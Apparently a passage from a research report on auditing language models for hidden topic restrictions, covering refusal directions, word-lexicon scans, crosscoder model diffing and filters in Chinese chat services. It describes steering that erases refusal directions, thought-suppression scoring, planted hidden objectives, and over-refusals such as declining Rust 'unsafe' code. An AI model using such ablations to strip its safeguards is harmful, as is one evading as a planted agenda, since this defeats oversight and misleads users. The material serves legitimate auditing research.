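In Qwen3.5-4B, μ accounted for 30% of the squared size of the differences, compared with 15% for the word effects. For 21 of the 24 harm words, the word's average shift pointed in a similar direction to μ (cosine of at least 0.82). The three exceptions, "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", also affected refusal least.

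Zhang and colleagues also checked that the direction affects behaviour. In all eight models they studied, adding the model's own direction to harmful prompts with no added word raised the refusal rate by 4 to 39 percentage points. When the same prompts contained an added harm word, subtracting the direction lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 28 points. Random directions of the same size changed the rate by at most 2 points.

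### How well the table predicts refusals

To test the table, the researchers drew 40 words from across its range and appended them to 64 new prompts, half of them harmful, that Qwen3.5-4B refuses about half the time. Words from the bottom 1% of the table lowered refusal by 16.5 points, and words from the top 1% raised it by 36.7 points. The rank correlation ρ between a word's score and its effect on refusal was 0.92, where 1 means the two orders match exactly.

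They then made a table for each of seven other models, using that model's own direction and eight prompts instead of 48. The results below show how well each model's own table and the Qwen3.5-4B table ranked the test words, and how much more often the model refused with words from the top 1% than with words from the bottom 1%.

| Model | ρ, own table | ρ, Qwen3.5-4B table | Top minus bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
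| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.96 | 0.74 | 71 points |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.82 | 0.76 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.92 | – | 53 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 50 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.78 | 0.70 | 32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.54 | 0.59 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.78 | 0.71 | 39 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.91 | 0.72 | 57 |

The tables differ between models. The other seven models' tables correlate with the Qwen3.5-4B table at between 0.36 (Phi) and 0.76 (Qwen3.5-9B), and only 60 words are in the top 1% (about 716 words) of all eight tables. A model's own table usually predicts its refusals better than the Qwen3.5-4B table does, but not for Llama or Qwen3.5-9B.

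The choice of test words affects these figures. Many came from the top and bottom of the table, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than with 40 random words. Two tables ranked another 16 differently, which makes a high correlation harder to reach and exaggerates the gap between a model's own table and the borrowed one. The results are still good evidence that the direction measures something real about open refusals in all eight models.

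Scanning is also fast. The Qwen3.5-4B scan took about 3.4 million readings, but for each one the model only had to process the added word and a few closing tokens, because it could reuse its computation for the prompt. Testing the same words with six requests each would require generating and labelling about 430,000 full replies.

### What is at the top of the table

The highest-scoring words in Qwen3.5-4B are sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes. The lowest-scoring are words for styles of writing, such as "poetic", "whimsical" and "sardonic". When the researchers appended ten low-scoring words to harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse, refusal fell by 30 points on average. They had not expected this result from the scan. They had guessed 24 reassuring words by hand, such as educational and professional terms, but none of the six groups of guesses lowered refusal significantly.

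However, the ranking depends heavily on which prompts the words are added to. Zhang and colleagues made a second table for Qwen3.5-4B using 40 ordinary prompts that the model almost never refuses. It correlated with the first table at only 0.32, and common harm words ranked much lower. The figures below are percentiles.

| Word | Added to refused prompts | Added to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
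| hack | 99th | 49th |
| meth | 98th | 42nd |
| gun | 98th | 65th |
| bomb | 97th | 70th |
| shoot | 91st | 25th |

The table from ordinary prompts would suit an auditor better, because the aim is to find subjects that trigger a refusal by themselves. But it predicted refusals less well (ρ = 0.55), partly because words such as "proteins" and "phytoplankton" scored high without changing refusal at all. The comparison somewhat favours the first table, since the test prompts, like the ones used to build it, were ones the model often refuses. A high score in either table is only a reason to test the word with real questions.

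### Would it find a political restriction?

The lexicon might not reveal a restriction on a topic such as Taiwan, because Zhang and colleagues fitted the direction on harm words. None of the top words they list names a political figure, place or event. They have released the full tables, so one could quickly check whether common names such as "Taiwan" and "Tibet" rank higher in the Qwen models than in Phi or Llama.

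A bigger problem is that Qwen3.5-4B seldom refuses political questions. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, gave the same model 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese on eight subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, and it refused none. An automated judge rated its answers for pro-Party framing on a scale from 1 to 5, and they averaged 5. Answers on matching Western subjects, such as the Kent State shootings, scored about 1.

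The exact score may be too high, because on another set of replies a human rater agreed with only 14 of the 43 that this judge labelled evasive. But the difference between Chinese and Western subjects is large, and counting refusals doesn't depend on the judge. Qwen3.5-4B therefore appears to have a strong political restriction, but it answers with the Party's account instead of refusing. Zhang and colleagues counted only explicit refusals, not silent changes of subject, so their tests could not have detected this restriction even if the political words had scored highly.

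Even when a model openly refuses political questions, its refusals might not follow the harm direction. Frank computed one direction from prompts on subjects sensitive to the Party and another from harmful requests, then compared the two in five models. In Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-7B, Phi-4-mini and Yi-1.5-9B, their cosine was close to zero at almost every layer. At a cosine of 0.05, a full step along the political direction moves the activations only a twentieth of a step along the harm direction, much as with prompt B in the two-number example. In the fifth model, GLM-4-9B, the cosine in early layers was 0.93 with one set of political prompts but only 0.16 with a broader set.

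These figures don't settle the question, because Frank's political direction comes from comparing sensitive subjects with other subjects, not refused questions with answered ones. A model could represent politics and harm separately and still use the same mechanism to refuse both. The evidence from Qwen3-8B is mixed. Frank reports that erasing the harm direction removed political censorship in that model, but in the detailed count of 48 replies, 35% were still refusals and 23% were evasive. That count includes weak interventions as well as strong ones, which may explain some of the difference.

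The number of prompts matters too. Frank initially estimated a cosine of 0.83 for Yi using eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, but the estimate fell to 0.06 with 120 pairs. He recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for comparing directions.

### Different refusals have different directions

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* measured how much refusal directions vary by computing one for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete requests and requests that treat the model as a human. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The individual cosines are uncertain because the paper used only 32 prompts per class, fewer than Frank recommends.

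Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse nearly everything, but the wording of the refusals differed. For example, adding the direction for humanising requests, which treat the model as a human, made the models stress that they aren't human. Erasing the safety direction stopped the models from refusing most safety-related requests, but they still declined about 30% to 50% of the incomplete, impossible or humanising ones.

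The researchers explain this with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Some features were active in many kinds of refusal, while others were active in only one or two. A harm-based scan could pick up a political restriction through the shared features, though the signal would probably be weaker than for a harm word. None of the 11 categories covers political censorship, so the study can't show how weak that signal would be.

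Two other studies suggest that a single direction misses much of a model's refusal behavior. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found that the directions for two categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B were about 75 degrees apart (cosine 0.26). As future work, it proposes clustering sparse-autoencoder features to discover other types of refusal without labels, which would suit an auditor with no prior list of topics. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that the direction for wrongly refused harmless prompts only partly matches the one for harmful requests, and that these harmless prompts vary along more dimensions. The lexicon scan combined the two, measuring a direction fitted on harm words in prompts that the model wrongly refuses.

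Model families also differ in what their refusals depend on. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped parts of the activations between matched requests to find out which information changes the decision to refuse. In OLMo-3, a single harm direction accounted for as much of the effect on refusal as a broader set of moral features did. In Llama, refusal depended on the broader moral content. Qwen's refusals also seemed to depend on more than harm, but the sample was too small to be sure. A direction fitted on harm words may therefore measure refusal more completely in some models than in others.

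### Fitting a direction to political refusals

García-Ferrero and colleagues fitted a direction to political refusals themselves, using 1,497 politically sensitive prompts and 3,712 ordinary ones. Their judge counts more than open refusals, so the direction also covers the avoidance that the fear lexicon would miss. At the best layer of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a prompt's projection onto this direction correlated at 0.84 with how strongly the model avoided the prompt.

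To test for cause, they steered three models away from refusal and measured how often each refused political and harmful prompts before and after.

| Model | Political prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B, reasoning | 92% → 24% | 99% → 99% |
| Qwen3-Next-4B, reasoning | 81% → 35% | 98% → 78% |
| Qwen3-Next-4B, no reasoning | 89% → 33% | 99% → 55% |

In the 80B model, political refusals fell sharply while the model refused harmful requests as often as before, so the two kinds of refusal are at least partly separate. In the 4B models, both fell. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that small models represent all refusals in similar ways. If they are right, a harm-based scan has a better chance of finding political refusals in a 4B model than in the much larger models that most people use. But this comparison covers only three models, and the separation also depended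 on the fitting data. Directions fitted only on prompts about China lowered the 80B model's refusal rate on harmful requests too, to between 81% and 91%.

García-Ferrero and colleagues needed 1,497 prompts on subjects already known to be sensitive, which an auditor without a list doesn't have. A few known restrictions might be enough, though, if the direction extends to related subjects that nobody has listed.

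Frank's data offers some support for this. He trained a classifier on the activations for five politically sensitive subjects and tested it on a sixth, repeating this for all six subjects. Average accuracy was between 94% and 100% in eight models. Testing on an unseen subject was necessary because, with only 48 prompts, the classifier could fit even randomly shuffled labels perfectly.

But Microsoft's Phi-4-mini also reached 99%, and it isn't known to have a restriction on Chinese politics. Yi-1.5-9B also represents these subjects distinctly, yet it refused none of the English questions. The classifier was therefore detecting political sensitivity, whether or not the model avoids the subject. An auditor who used such a classifier to scan a large vocabulary would get a list of controversial subjects, many of which the model discusses freely. Fitting the direction on the model's behavior, as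 Cyberey and Evans do, should reduce this problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) needs no labels because it compares two models' activations. In Qwen2.5, this comparison ranked China-sensitive subjects first among all topic groups.

### A direction for thought suppression

For models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, thought suppression (closing the reasoning section as soon as it opens) may be a better signal than refusal. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model of this kind, Cyberey and Evans found thought suppression on 75% of sensitive prompts, 5% of harmful ones and 2% of harmless ones. A scan based on it would therefore pick up far fewer ordinary safety refusals.

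They scored each prompt by the model's first choice after opening the reasoning section:

suppression = P(close the section at once) − P(start reasoning)

Cyberey and Evans used the score, which ranges from −1 to 1, to fit a direction. Projections onto that direction tracked the score more closely than projections onto the refusal direction tracked refusals. Moving activations against the direction made the model reason about Tiananmen and Taiwan again, which is evidence that the direction helps cause the suppression.

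An auditor could also use the suppression score without fitting a direction. The score requires only one next-token prediction per question and no written answer, so scanning tens of thousands of subjects would be practical. It would also catch the deflections that often follow suppressed reasoning. As far as the published results show, nobody has tried this on a broad vocabulary. It would work only on models that suppress their reasoning in this way, and the auditor would still have to test the highest-scoring subjects with ordinary questions.

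### Why single words are not enough

The lexicon leaves out many topics that are likely to be restricted. It contains only single English words, so it has no entry for "Falun Gong", a date such as 4 June or a person's full name. It includes words that are one token in the model's vocabulary and the 50,000 most frequent English words, but a restriction that nobody suspects is more likely to involve a rare name. Adding phrases and other languages would be easy, but someone would have to choose them.

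Restrictions on combinations of words are harder to find. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* found that Chinese-developed models refuse requests to organise collective action much more often than requests that only express a political position. They still refused 42% of the anti-government requests with little potential for collective action. The political target and the type of activity both matter, so a model may refuse a request containing "sit-in" and "Chongqing" even if neither word scores highly alone. Scanning every pair of the 71,583 words would require about 2.6 billion tests. Combining only the highest-scoring words would be much quicker but would miss pairs in which neither word scores highly alone.

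Zhang and colleagues' own results show how much context matters. They replaced the highest-scoring word in each of several hundred prompts with a synonym. The difference between the two words' scores in the table barely predicted how much refusal would change (ρ between −0.05 and 0.16). The shift that the replacement caused in the actual prompt predicted this change much better (ρ between 0.31 and 0.80). The direction also separated safe uses of "kill" from dangerous ones.

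Scoring whole questions would therefore make more sense than scoring single words. An auditor could generate a million varied questions, compute each one's projection, and use the available queries on those with the highest scores. The auditor should also test a random sample of low-scoring questions to see how many restrictions the direction misses.

### What an auditor can do without the weights

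Users can't compute activations for a model available only through an online service, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the experiments with added and replaced words need only the model's replies. They tested only open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

The auditor tests a candidate word by appending it to prompts that the service sometimes refuses, then comparing the refusal rate with the rate when a neutral word is appended instead. In the eight open models, appending a harm word raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points, which is large enough to detect with a modest number of replies. Testing the whole vocabulary of 71,583 words would be impractical, because ten prompts per word and ten replies per prompt would take about 7.2 million queries. A shortlist of 500 words would take 50,000.

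An open model's table could supply the shortlist. The Qwen3.5-4B table predicted the effects of words on the seven other models with correlations between 0.59 and 0.85. But a borrowed table works best for words that most models react to, and a restriction that only one company has imposed is the least likely to appear in another company's model. An open model from the same developer is a better source. Its internal direction would not work on the closed model, but the auditor needs only its list of words.

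Replacing words can help distinguish a restricted topic from a reaction to one word. If a model refuses a harmless question about "killing" a computer process but answers the same question with "stopping", the subject isn't restricted. The ferry disaster is probably a restricted subject if the model refuses every wording of a question about it. In harmless prompts that the eight models refused, replacing one word lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2.

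Some of that effect came from changes in meaning. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna as an independent check, and it rated only 61% of the replacements as keeping the request's meaning, while Claude Haiku 5.5 rated 79% that way. For the replacements that both models accepted, refusal still fell by 2 to 16 points. An auditor who uses this test should check that each new wording keeps the meaning before concluding that a single word caused the refusal.

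## Comparing one model with another

A model that refuses every wording of a question may be following a rule that nearly all chat models follow. To check, an auditor can ask other companies' models the same question. If they answer it and the audited model doesn't, the audited model's developer may have chosen to restrict the topic.

### Local and global censorship

Naseh and colleagues use "global censorship" for a refusal that the audited model shares with a set of reference models, such as a refusal to help with a cyberattack. They use "local censorship" for avoidance that the reference models don't share, including slogans and misleading answers as well as refusals. Neither term covers a topic that only some of the reference models avoid.

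They collected examples of local censorship in DeepSeek R1 in four steps:

1. They took 1,965 articles from an archive of material deleted from the Chinese internet, which the news organisation China Digital Times maintains, and drew up 96 categories of sensitive subjects.
2. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions on these subjects. The researchers also searched two datasets of about 85 million posts each, from Reddit and Twitter, for clearly worded questions on the same subjects.
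3. They dropped any question that at least one of three reference models (o3-mini-high, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B-Instruct) flagged as unsafe or harmful.
4. They put the remaining questions to R1 and kept the ones it avoided.

This produced the 10,030 prompts, about 90% of them from social media. The third step checks whether a reference model objects to a question, not whether it answers well. GPT-4o could classify a question as harmless and still answer it evasively, so some prompts may concern subjects that the reference models also avoid.

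The researchers then had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories. R1 avoided all 30 in 66 categories and more than 90% in 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward. The researchers don't report asking the reference models these new questions, so the rates measure how often R1 avoided the questions but not how much of that avoidance is specific to R1.

Other models avoided far fewer of the original 10,030 prompts than R1 did. DeepSeek-V3 avoided 13.4%, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 prompts. The comparison is biased against R1 because the researchers kept only prompts that R1 avoided, which guarantees it a score of 100%. But R1 also avoided nearly all of the new questions, so the selection can't explain most of the gap.

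The results for the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs are harder to interpret. Naseh and colleagues found that these models avoided at most 0.3% of the prompts. Yet Rager and colleagues found many political refusals in the 70-billion-parameter version, and Cyberey and Evans often saw thought suppression in a 7-billion-parameter one. Rager and colleagues used many requests in Chinese, which may account for part of the difference. The software could matter too, since a program that writes the first words of the reasoning section for the model would stop it from closing that section at once. An auditor comparing two models should run both with the same settings.

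The models also have to be given the same task. R1 summarised and translated the China Digital Times articles with no sign of avoidance, but it avoided direct questions on the same subjects. If one model gets a question and another gets an article to summarise, the difference in their refusal rates is not evidence of a difference between their developers.

### Reading a table of differences

Suppose an auditor measures how often three invented models avoid four topics. Model A is the one under audit. The last column shows A's rate minus the higher of the other two rates, in percentage points.

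| Topic | Model A | Model B | Model C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a nerve agent | 98% | 97% | 99% | −1 |
| The 1994 ferry sinking | 90% | 4% | 6% | +84 |
| Lawsuits over AI training data | 80% | 85% | 78% | −5 |
| Rail fares | 0% | 2% | 1% | −2 |

The ferry sinking stands out. But the lawsuits score nearly the same as rail fares, even though model A avoids the lawsuits 80% of the time and always answers questions about fares. All three developers might be defendants in such lawsuits, which would give them the same reason to make their models avoid the topic. An auditor who kept only the last column would miss this restriction, so the record should include the original rates too.

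The choice of reference models also matters. If model B came from the ferry company's home country and avoided the sinking 88% of the time, the difference would fall from 84 points to 2. Subtracting the average of B and C instead of the higher rate would leave a noticeable difference of 43 points. The average is better for a first search, while the highest rate is better for showing that a restriction is unique to one model.

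Small samples produce false differences. If two models both avoid a topic 30% of the time and each receives six independent requests, the audited model will avoid at least three more requests than the other in about 5.5% of such tests. Among 1,000 such topics, about 55 would look like local restrictions. As with refusals in general, the remedy is to retest the apparent differences with new questions.

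### Letting disagreement choose the questions

Comparing models doesn't require a list of subjects, although Naseh and colleagues needed one to start from. An auditor can generate many varied questions and keep the ones on which the models' answers differ.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They were looking for gaps and contradictions in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. They started with 3,307 values that an earlier study had identified in Claude's conversations, such as "national sovereignty" and "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 write requests that force a choice between the two. For each request, they also generated versions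 in which the user clearly leans towards one value. Removing failed attempts left more than 410,000 scenarios, including a varied subset of 300,000.

Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each scenario, from 0 for an answer that strongly opposes a value to 6 for one that strongly favours it, and the researchers scored each answer against that scale. Their measure of disagreement was

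D = the larger of the two standard deviations, one for each value

where each standard deviation is taken over the models' scores. They counted disagreement as high if D was at least 1.5. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial divergence across most of the models, and 43,960 remained after the researchers removed similar ones.

This measure is better at finding splits between groups of models than at finding one model that behaves differently:

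| Scores of the 12 models | Standard deviation | Counted as high? |
|---|---|---|
| Six score 0, six score 3 | 1.50 | yes |
| Five score 0, seven score 4 | 1.97 | yes |
| One scores 0, eleven score 5 | 1.38 | no |
| One scores 0, eleven score 6 | 1.66 | yes |

A restriction in a single model would therefore pass only if that model were at the opposite end of the scale from all the others. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues also counted outliers, meaning answers that differ by at least 4 points from those of at least 9 of the other 11 models. This catches a single unusual model but would miss a restriction that all 5 OpenAI models share, because each would differ from only 7 others. An auditor should use both measures.

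Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most outliers, for different reasons. Grok 4 sometimes did what most models declined to do, such as telling an undecided voter to choose Kamala Harris. Claude models were sometimes outliers because they declined a request, as when three of them would not write a letter to a grieving user in the voice of the user's late father. Outliers caused by declining are the useful ones for finding topic restrictions.

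Zhang, Sleight and colleagues also examined refusals in the scenarios with high disagreement. OpenAI's o3 refused outright more often than any other model, while Claude models usually gave some explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with less than 10% of the requests, but the scenarios were chosen for being contentious, so this rate is a poor guide to everyday use. OpenAI's models gave more outright refusals on chemical risks than on other topics. Claude 4 Opus gave more on biological risks, which the researchers attribute to a separate classifier that Anthropic runs with it.

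Some of these refusals would be hard to predict. Claude 4 Opus declined to provide a study plan for synthetic biology. Several larger models refused to write code using "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust, while smaller models wrote it. "Unsafe" is an ordinary technical term in Rust, so someone listing sensitive topics by hand would probably not think to include it.

The method can still miss topics that the models writing the questions avoid. The researchers report that their scenarios under-represent serious biological and chemical risks because safety measures blocked many attempts to write them. If o3 and Claude both avoided a political subject, few questions would cover it, so adding question-writing models from other developers would help. Questions built from pairs of values also reach particular events only by chance, so an auditor looking for topics could pair places,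 decades and institutions instead.

Ordinary user messages are another source of questions. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes methods that compare two models' replies to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and summarise the differences as statements of the form "Model A does X more". The paper then tests these statements on another 500 prompts. This approach needs no list of topics, but it is better at finding broad habits than narrow restrictions. If one prompt in 10,000 mentions the ferry sinking, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including one.

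### One dictionary for two models

Comparing replies can reveal a restriction only if one of the questions triggers it. An auditor with both models' weights can instead compare how they represent ordinary text. This is called model diffing, and researchers often do it with sparse autoencoders, which learn dictionaries of features. Ideally, each feature represents a recognisable concept, such as Taiwan's political status.

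Two separately trained autoencoders produce two unrelated dictionaries. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for both models. As *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains, each feature has one strength for a given token but a separate direction in each model. The direction, or decoder vector, shows what the feature contributes to that model's activation. If d_A and d_B are a feature's decoder vectors in models A and B, its relative decoder norm is

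R_A = |d_A| / (|d_A| + |d_B|)

An R_A of 0.5 means the feature contributes equally to both models, and a value near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to A. For example, if d_A is (3, 4) and d_B is (0.6, 0.8), their lengths are 5 and 1, so R_A is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared features because training minimises the sum of both models' reconstruction errors. Suppose a crosscoder has room for one more feature. A concept both models represent would reduce each model's error by 1, for a total of 2. A concept only A represents would reduce A's error by 1.5 and leave B's unchanged. Training favours the shared concept, even though the other would reduce A's error more.

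Jiralerspong and Bricken introduced the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* to correct this. It reserves part of the dictionary for each model and fixes the other model's decoder vectors at zero, so R_A is exactly 1 for A's reserved features. Only A's error influences what those features learn. In the example, the exclusive concept now gives the larger reduction, 1.5 compared with 1, so a reserved feature learns that concept.

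The same arithmetic suggests where false positives come from. Once some of the reserved features cover everything unique to A, the rest can still reduce A's error by copying a shared concept. These copies look exclusive to A only because of their position in the dictionary.

### Training and testing the crosscoder

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. They also compared OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further. Each dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model and 90% shared. For each comparison, they used 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web text and half from chats.

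Models divide text into tokens differently, so the program has to align the text before it can pair their activations. One model may treat "1989" as a single token, while another splits it into "198" and "9". The program extends the shorter piece until the text matches, then pairs the activations at the last token of each piece. This worked for more than 99% of the 1,000 sample texts checked for each pair of models. Collecting the activations took about a day on three H100 graphics processors, and training took another day on one processor. Many university labs have access to that much computing power.

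They first tested the design on artificial data with a known answer. They created 2,048 concepts, with 51 exclusive to each of two simulated models, and generated 800 million activation pairs. The dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the ordinary one, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts, as it probably is for real models. It also usually produced more false positives. The test was somewhat idealised, because the same linear transformation and constant shift turned every shared concept in the first simulated model into its counterpart in the second, and real models may not correspond so neatly.

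### The features it found

To see what a feature does, the researchers strengthened it by adding its decoder vector to the model's activations, or weakened it by subtracting the vector.

| Model | Feature | Turned up | Turned down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | repeats official positions | answers questions about Tiananmen that it normally refuses |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | insists that the United States is superior | no clear effect |
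| GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright refusal | refuses a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds | stops refusing, but mostly invents the requested text |

The comparison also found narrower Qwen features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's foreign lending, and a second Party-alignment feature in the DeepSeek model. Nobody gave the crosscoder any topics, but Jiralerspong and Bricken expected political features because they had read Rager and colleagues' work. They had not expected the copyright refusal, so it is the best evidence that the method can find a restriction nobody was looking for. It is only one case, though, and an auditor might well have tested copyright anyway.

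The two main political features were each tested on 30 prompts at a range of strengths, and Claude 4.1 Opus rated the replies. Turning up the Party feature made Qwen's replies align more with the Party's positions, and turning it down made them align less. Turning up the American feature had a similarly strong effect on Llama. Neither feature had much effect in the other model.

They also gave features an exclusivity score. They trained a separate linear map between the models, used it to carry a feature from one model to the other, and had Claude rate how similarly the two models behaved when the feature was turned up. A score of 5 means the behaviours had nothing in common. All the political and copyright features in the table scored 5, but so did features for hiking trails, leap years and severe winter weather. Qwen can discuss hiking, so a score of 5 doesn't show that the models differ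 in any way a user would notice. The researchers limit their claim to how a model represents a concept, and don't infer that the other model lacks it.

### Thousands of false leads

The sections reserved for Qwen and Llama each contained 6,553 features. Of these, 5,129 of Qwen's and 4,133 of Llama's were active and had an explanation that predicted when they activated. Anthropic, which supported the project, says the method is "not a silver bullet" and that one comparison can produce thousands of unique features.

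Claude 4.1 Opus read the explanations and flagged 251 Qwen features and 351 Llama features as potentially important. Most of these were about violence, hacking, sexual content and other general safety subjects, and many had close equivalents in both models' reserved sections. The four Qwen political features with clear effects would make up 1.6% of the 251 if all four were flagged.

This screening also brings back a kind of prior list, because Claude was instructed to flag features related to harm, with examples such as racism, censorship and medical misinformation. A feature for the ferry sinking would probably have an explanation like "references to maritime accidents", which Claude would be unlikely to flag. An auditor could avoid this problem by testing behaviour instead, using six requests about the subject of each of the 5,129 Qwen features. Putting these requests to both models would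 produce about 62,000 replies, which is practical for models of this size.

Retraining the crosscoder also changes which features it finds. The table shows which Qwen features appeared in three runs that differed only in their random starting point.

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party alignment | yes | yes | yes |
| Taiwan | yes | yes | no |
| Hong Kong | yes | no | yes |
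| Foreign lending | yes | no | yes |
| Falun Gong | yes | no | no |
| COVID-19 origins | yes | no | no |
| South China Sea | no | yes | no |

Only the broadest feature appeared every time, so an auditor who wants specific topics should train several crosscoders and combine the results. Even so, the ordinary crosscoder did worse. It found one broad version of the Party feature, ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so an auditor checking the top 1,000 would have missed it.

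### Restrictions without a unique feature

Even a perfect list of exclusive features could miss some restrictions. Two models may both have a feature for the ferry sinking, while only one has learned to refuse when it is active. The feature would then be in the shared section and would not look unusual. Frank's classifier worked as well on Phi-4-mini as on the Chinese models, which makes this a realistic concern.

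Anthropic researchers note in the Transformer Circuits Thread that a feature shared by two models can also indicate a difference between them if its decoder vectors point in different directions. This comparison is easiest between two versions of the same model, because unrelated models have no common set of directions.

Comparing models is also harder when their architectures differ. Many of the largest models, including R1, are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a mixture-of-experts model with a dense model, which uses its whole network for every token. The crosscoder accounted for about 87% of the variation in the activations, but it found far fewer features specific to the mixture-of-experts model, and the paper concludes that crosscoders need significant changes to capture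 such differences well. GPT-OSS-20B is also a mixture-of-experts model, so the copyright result shows that the method can work on models with different architectures, though not how much it misses.

### Is any reference model neutral?

Every comparison depends on the reference model, and every chat model reflects its developer's choices. At one point, Naseh and colleagues treat o3-mini-high as "relatively unbiased" on subjects sensitive in China. That assumption may be reasonable for Tiananmen, but it would be a poor one for a subject OpenAI has reasons to avoid. The crosscoder results show the same problem with Llama, which has a national slant of its own.

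Using several reference models reduces the influence of any one developer. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) train one feature dictionary on a panel of four models, then fit a new model to it and look for features in whatever the dictionary can't reconstruct. To test the method, they planted three hidden objectives, including promotion of an invented dessert brand, in both Mistral and Qwen2.5. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six paired runs. They also tried an ordinary crosscoder and a single-model autoencoder on Mistral, and neither found the objectives.

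Wu and Che found a cluster of features in Qwen2.5, in which nothing had been planted, for emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting public order above individual rights. Changing the cluster's strength changed how often the model refused political prompts but did not affect 100 unrelated control prompts. They present this as a difference from their panel and make no claim about Qwen in isolation. That caution is warranted because the panel consisted of three American models (Llama, Gemma and OLMo) and one French model (Mistral). A restriction common to Western developers would already be in the panel's dictionary and would not stand out.

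A model's answers can also be compared with its own answers to parallel questions. Frank wrote 32 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and matched each with a Western parallel, pairing Xinjiang, for example, with the internment of Japanese Americans. For 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model avoided the Chinese version but not the Western one. This is a lenient criterion, because one model is enough to count a pair. But the design doesn't require any other model to be neutral, only that the two questions be equally difficult and provocative.

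A model can also be compared with its developer's published rules. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Comparing those models with one another would not have revealed this restriction, because they all refused. The researchers noticed it because OpenAI's specification tells its models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Such documents leave room for interpretation, however. The three models that judged whether answers followed the specification agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42.

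If every model avoids a subject and no published rule mentions it, the auditor has to rely on the avoidance rate itself. In the invented table, model A avoids the subject of lawsuits over AI training data 80% of the time. If A has the information to answer, that is a topic restriction regardless of what models B and C do. The comparison shows only that A's developer is not the only one with this restriction.

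## Tracing an avoided topic to its cause

Comparing models can show that one of them avoids a topic, but not why. Suppose a chat service apologises whenever someone asks about the 1994 ferry sinking. The developer may have trained the model to refuse, or a filter may have blocked the question before it reached the model. The company may have accidentally changed the model's behaviour while deploying it. The model may have no information about the sinking, or it may respond cautiously to questions about any fatal disaster. The apology can look the same in all five cases, so the auditor has to change one condition at a time and see which change produces an answer.

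### Training: run the weights alone

Training changes a model's weights, so a trained restriction goes wherever the weights go. If the weights are public, the auditor can run them at full precision on a separate computer, with no company filter and no hidden instructions, and ask the same questions. Repeating the questions on a compressed copy and on the hosted service gives a pattern that points to a cause:

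| Full-precision weights | Compressed weights | Hosted service | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| avoids | avoids | avoids | training, ignorance or general caution |
| answers | avoids | avoids | compression |
| answers | answers | avoids | a filter, hidden instructions or another service setting |
| avoids | avoids | answers | different instructions or a different version of the model |

The auditor has to use the same questions, language and sampling settings for all three columns, with enough repeats that chance can't explain the pattern. The hosted model may also be newer than the public weights. In the first row, the auditor still has to rule out the model's ignorance and caution before attributing the avoidance to training.

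Most commercial models have no public weights, so an auditor has to look for traces that a filter or a service setting leaves in the replies.

### Filters around the model

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces in five chat services. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, for a total of 240 queries. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, a program typed every query into every service five times, starting a new chat each time. The researchers recorded what the page displayed and decrypted the traffic between the browser and the company's server.

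The traffic included content that users could not see. When the program asked Qwen "Who is the leader of China?", the server sent back the model's answer, which named Xi Jinping, but a filter removed it and the page displayed a content security warning instead.

The services blocked queries at three stages:

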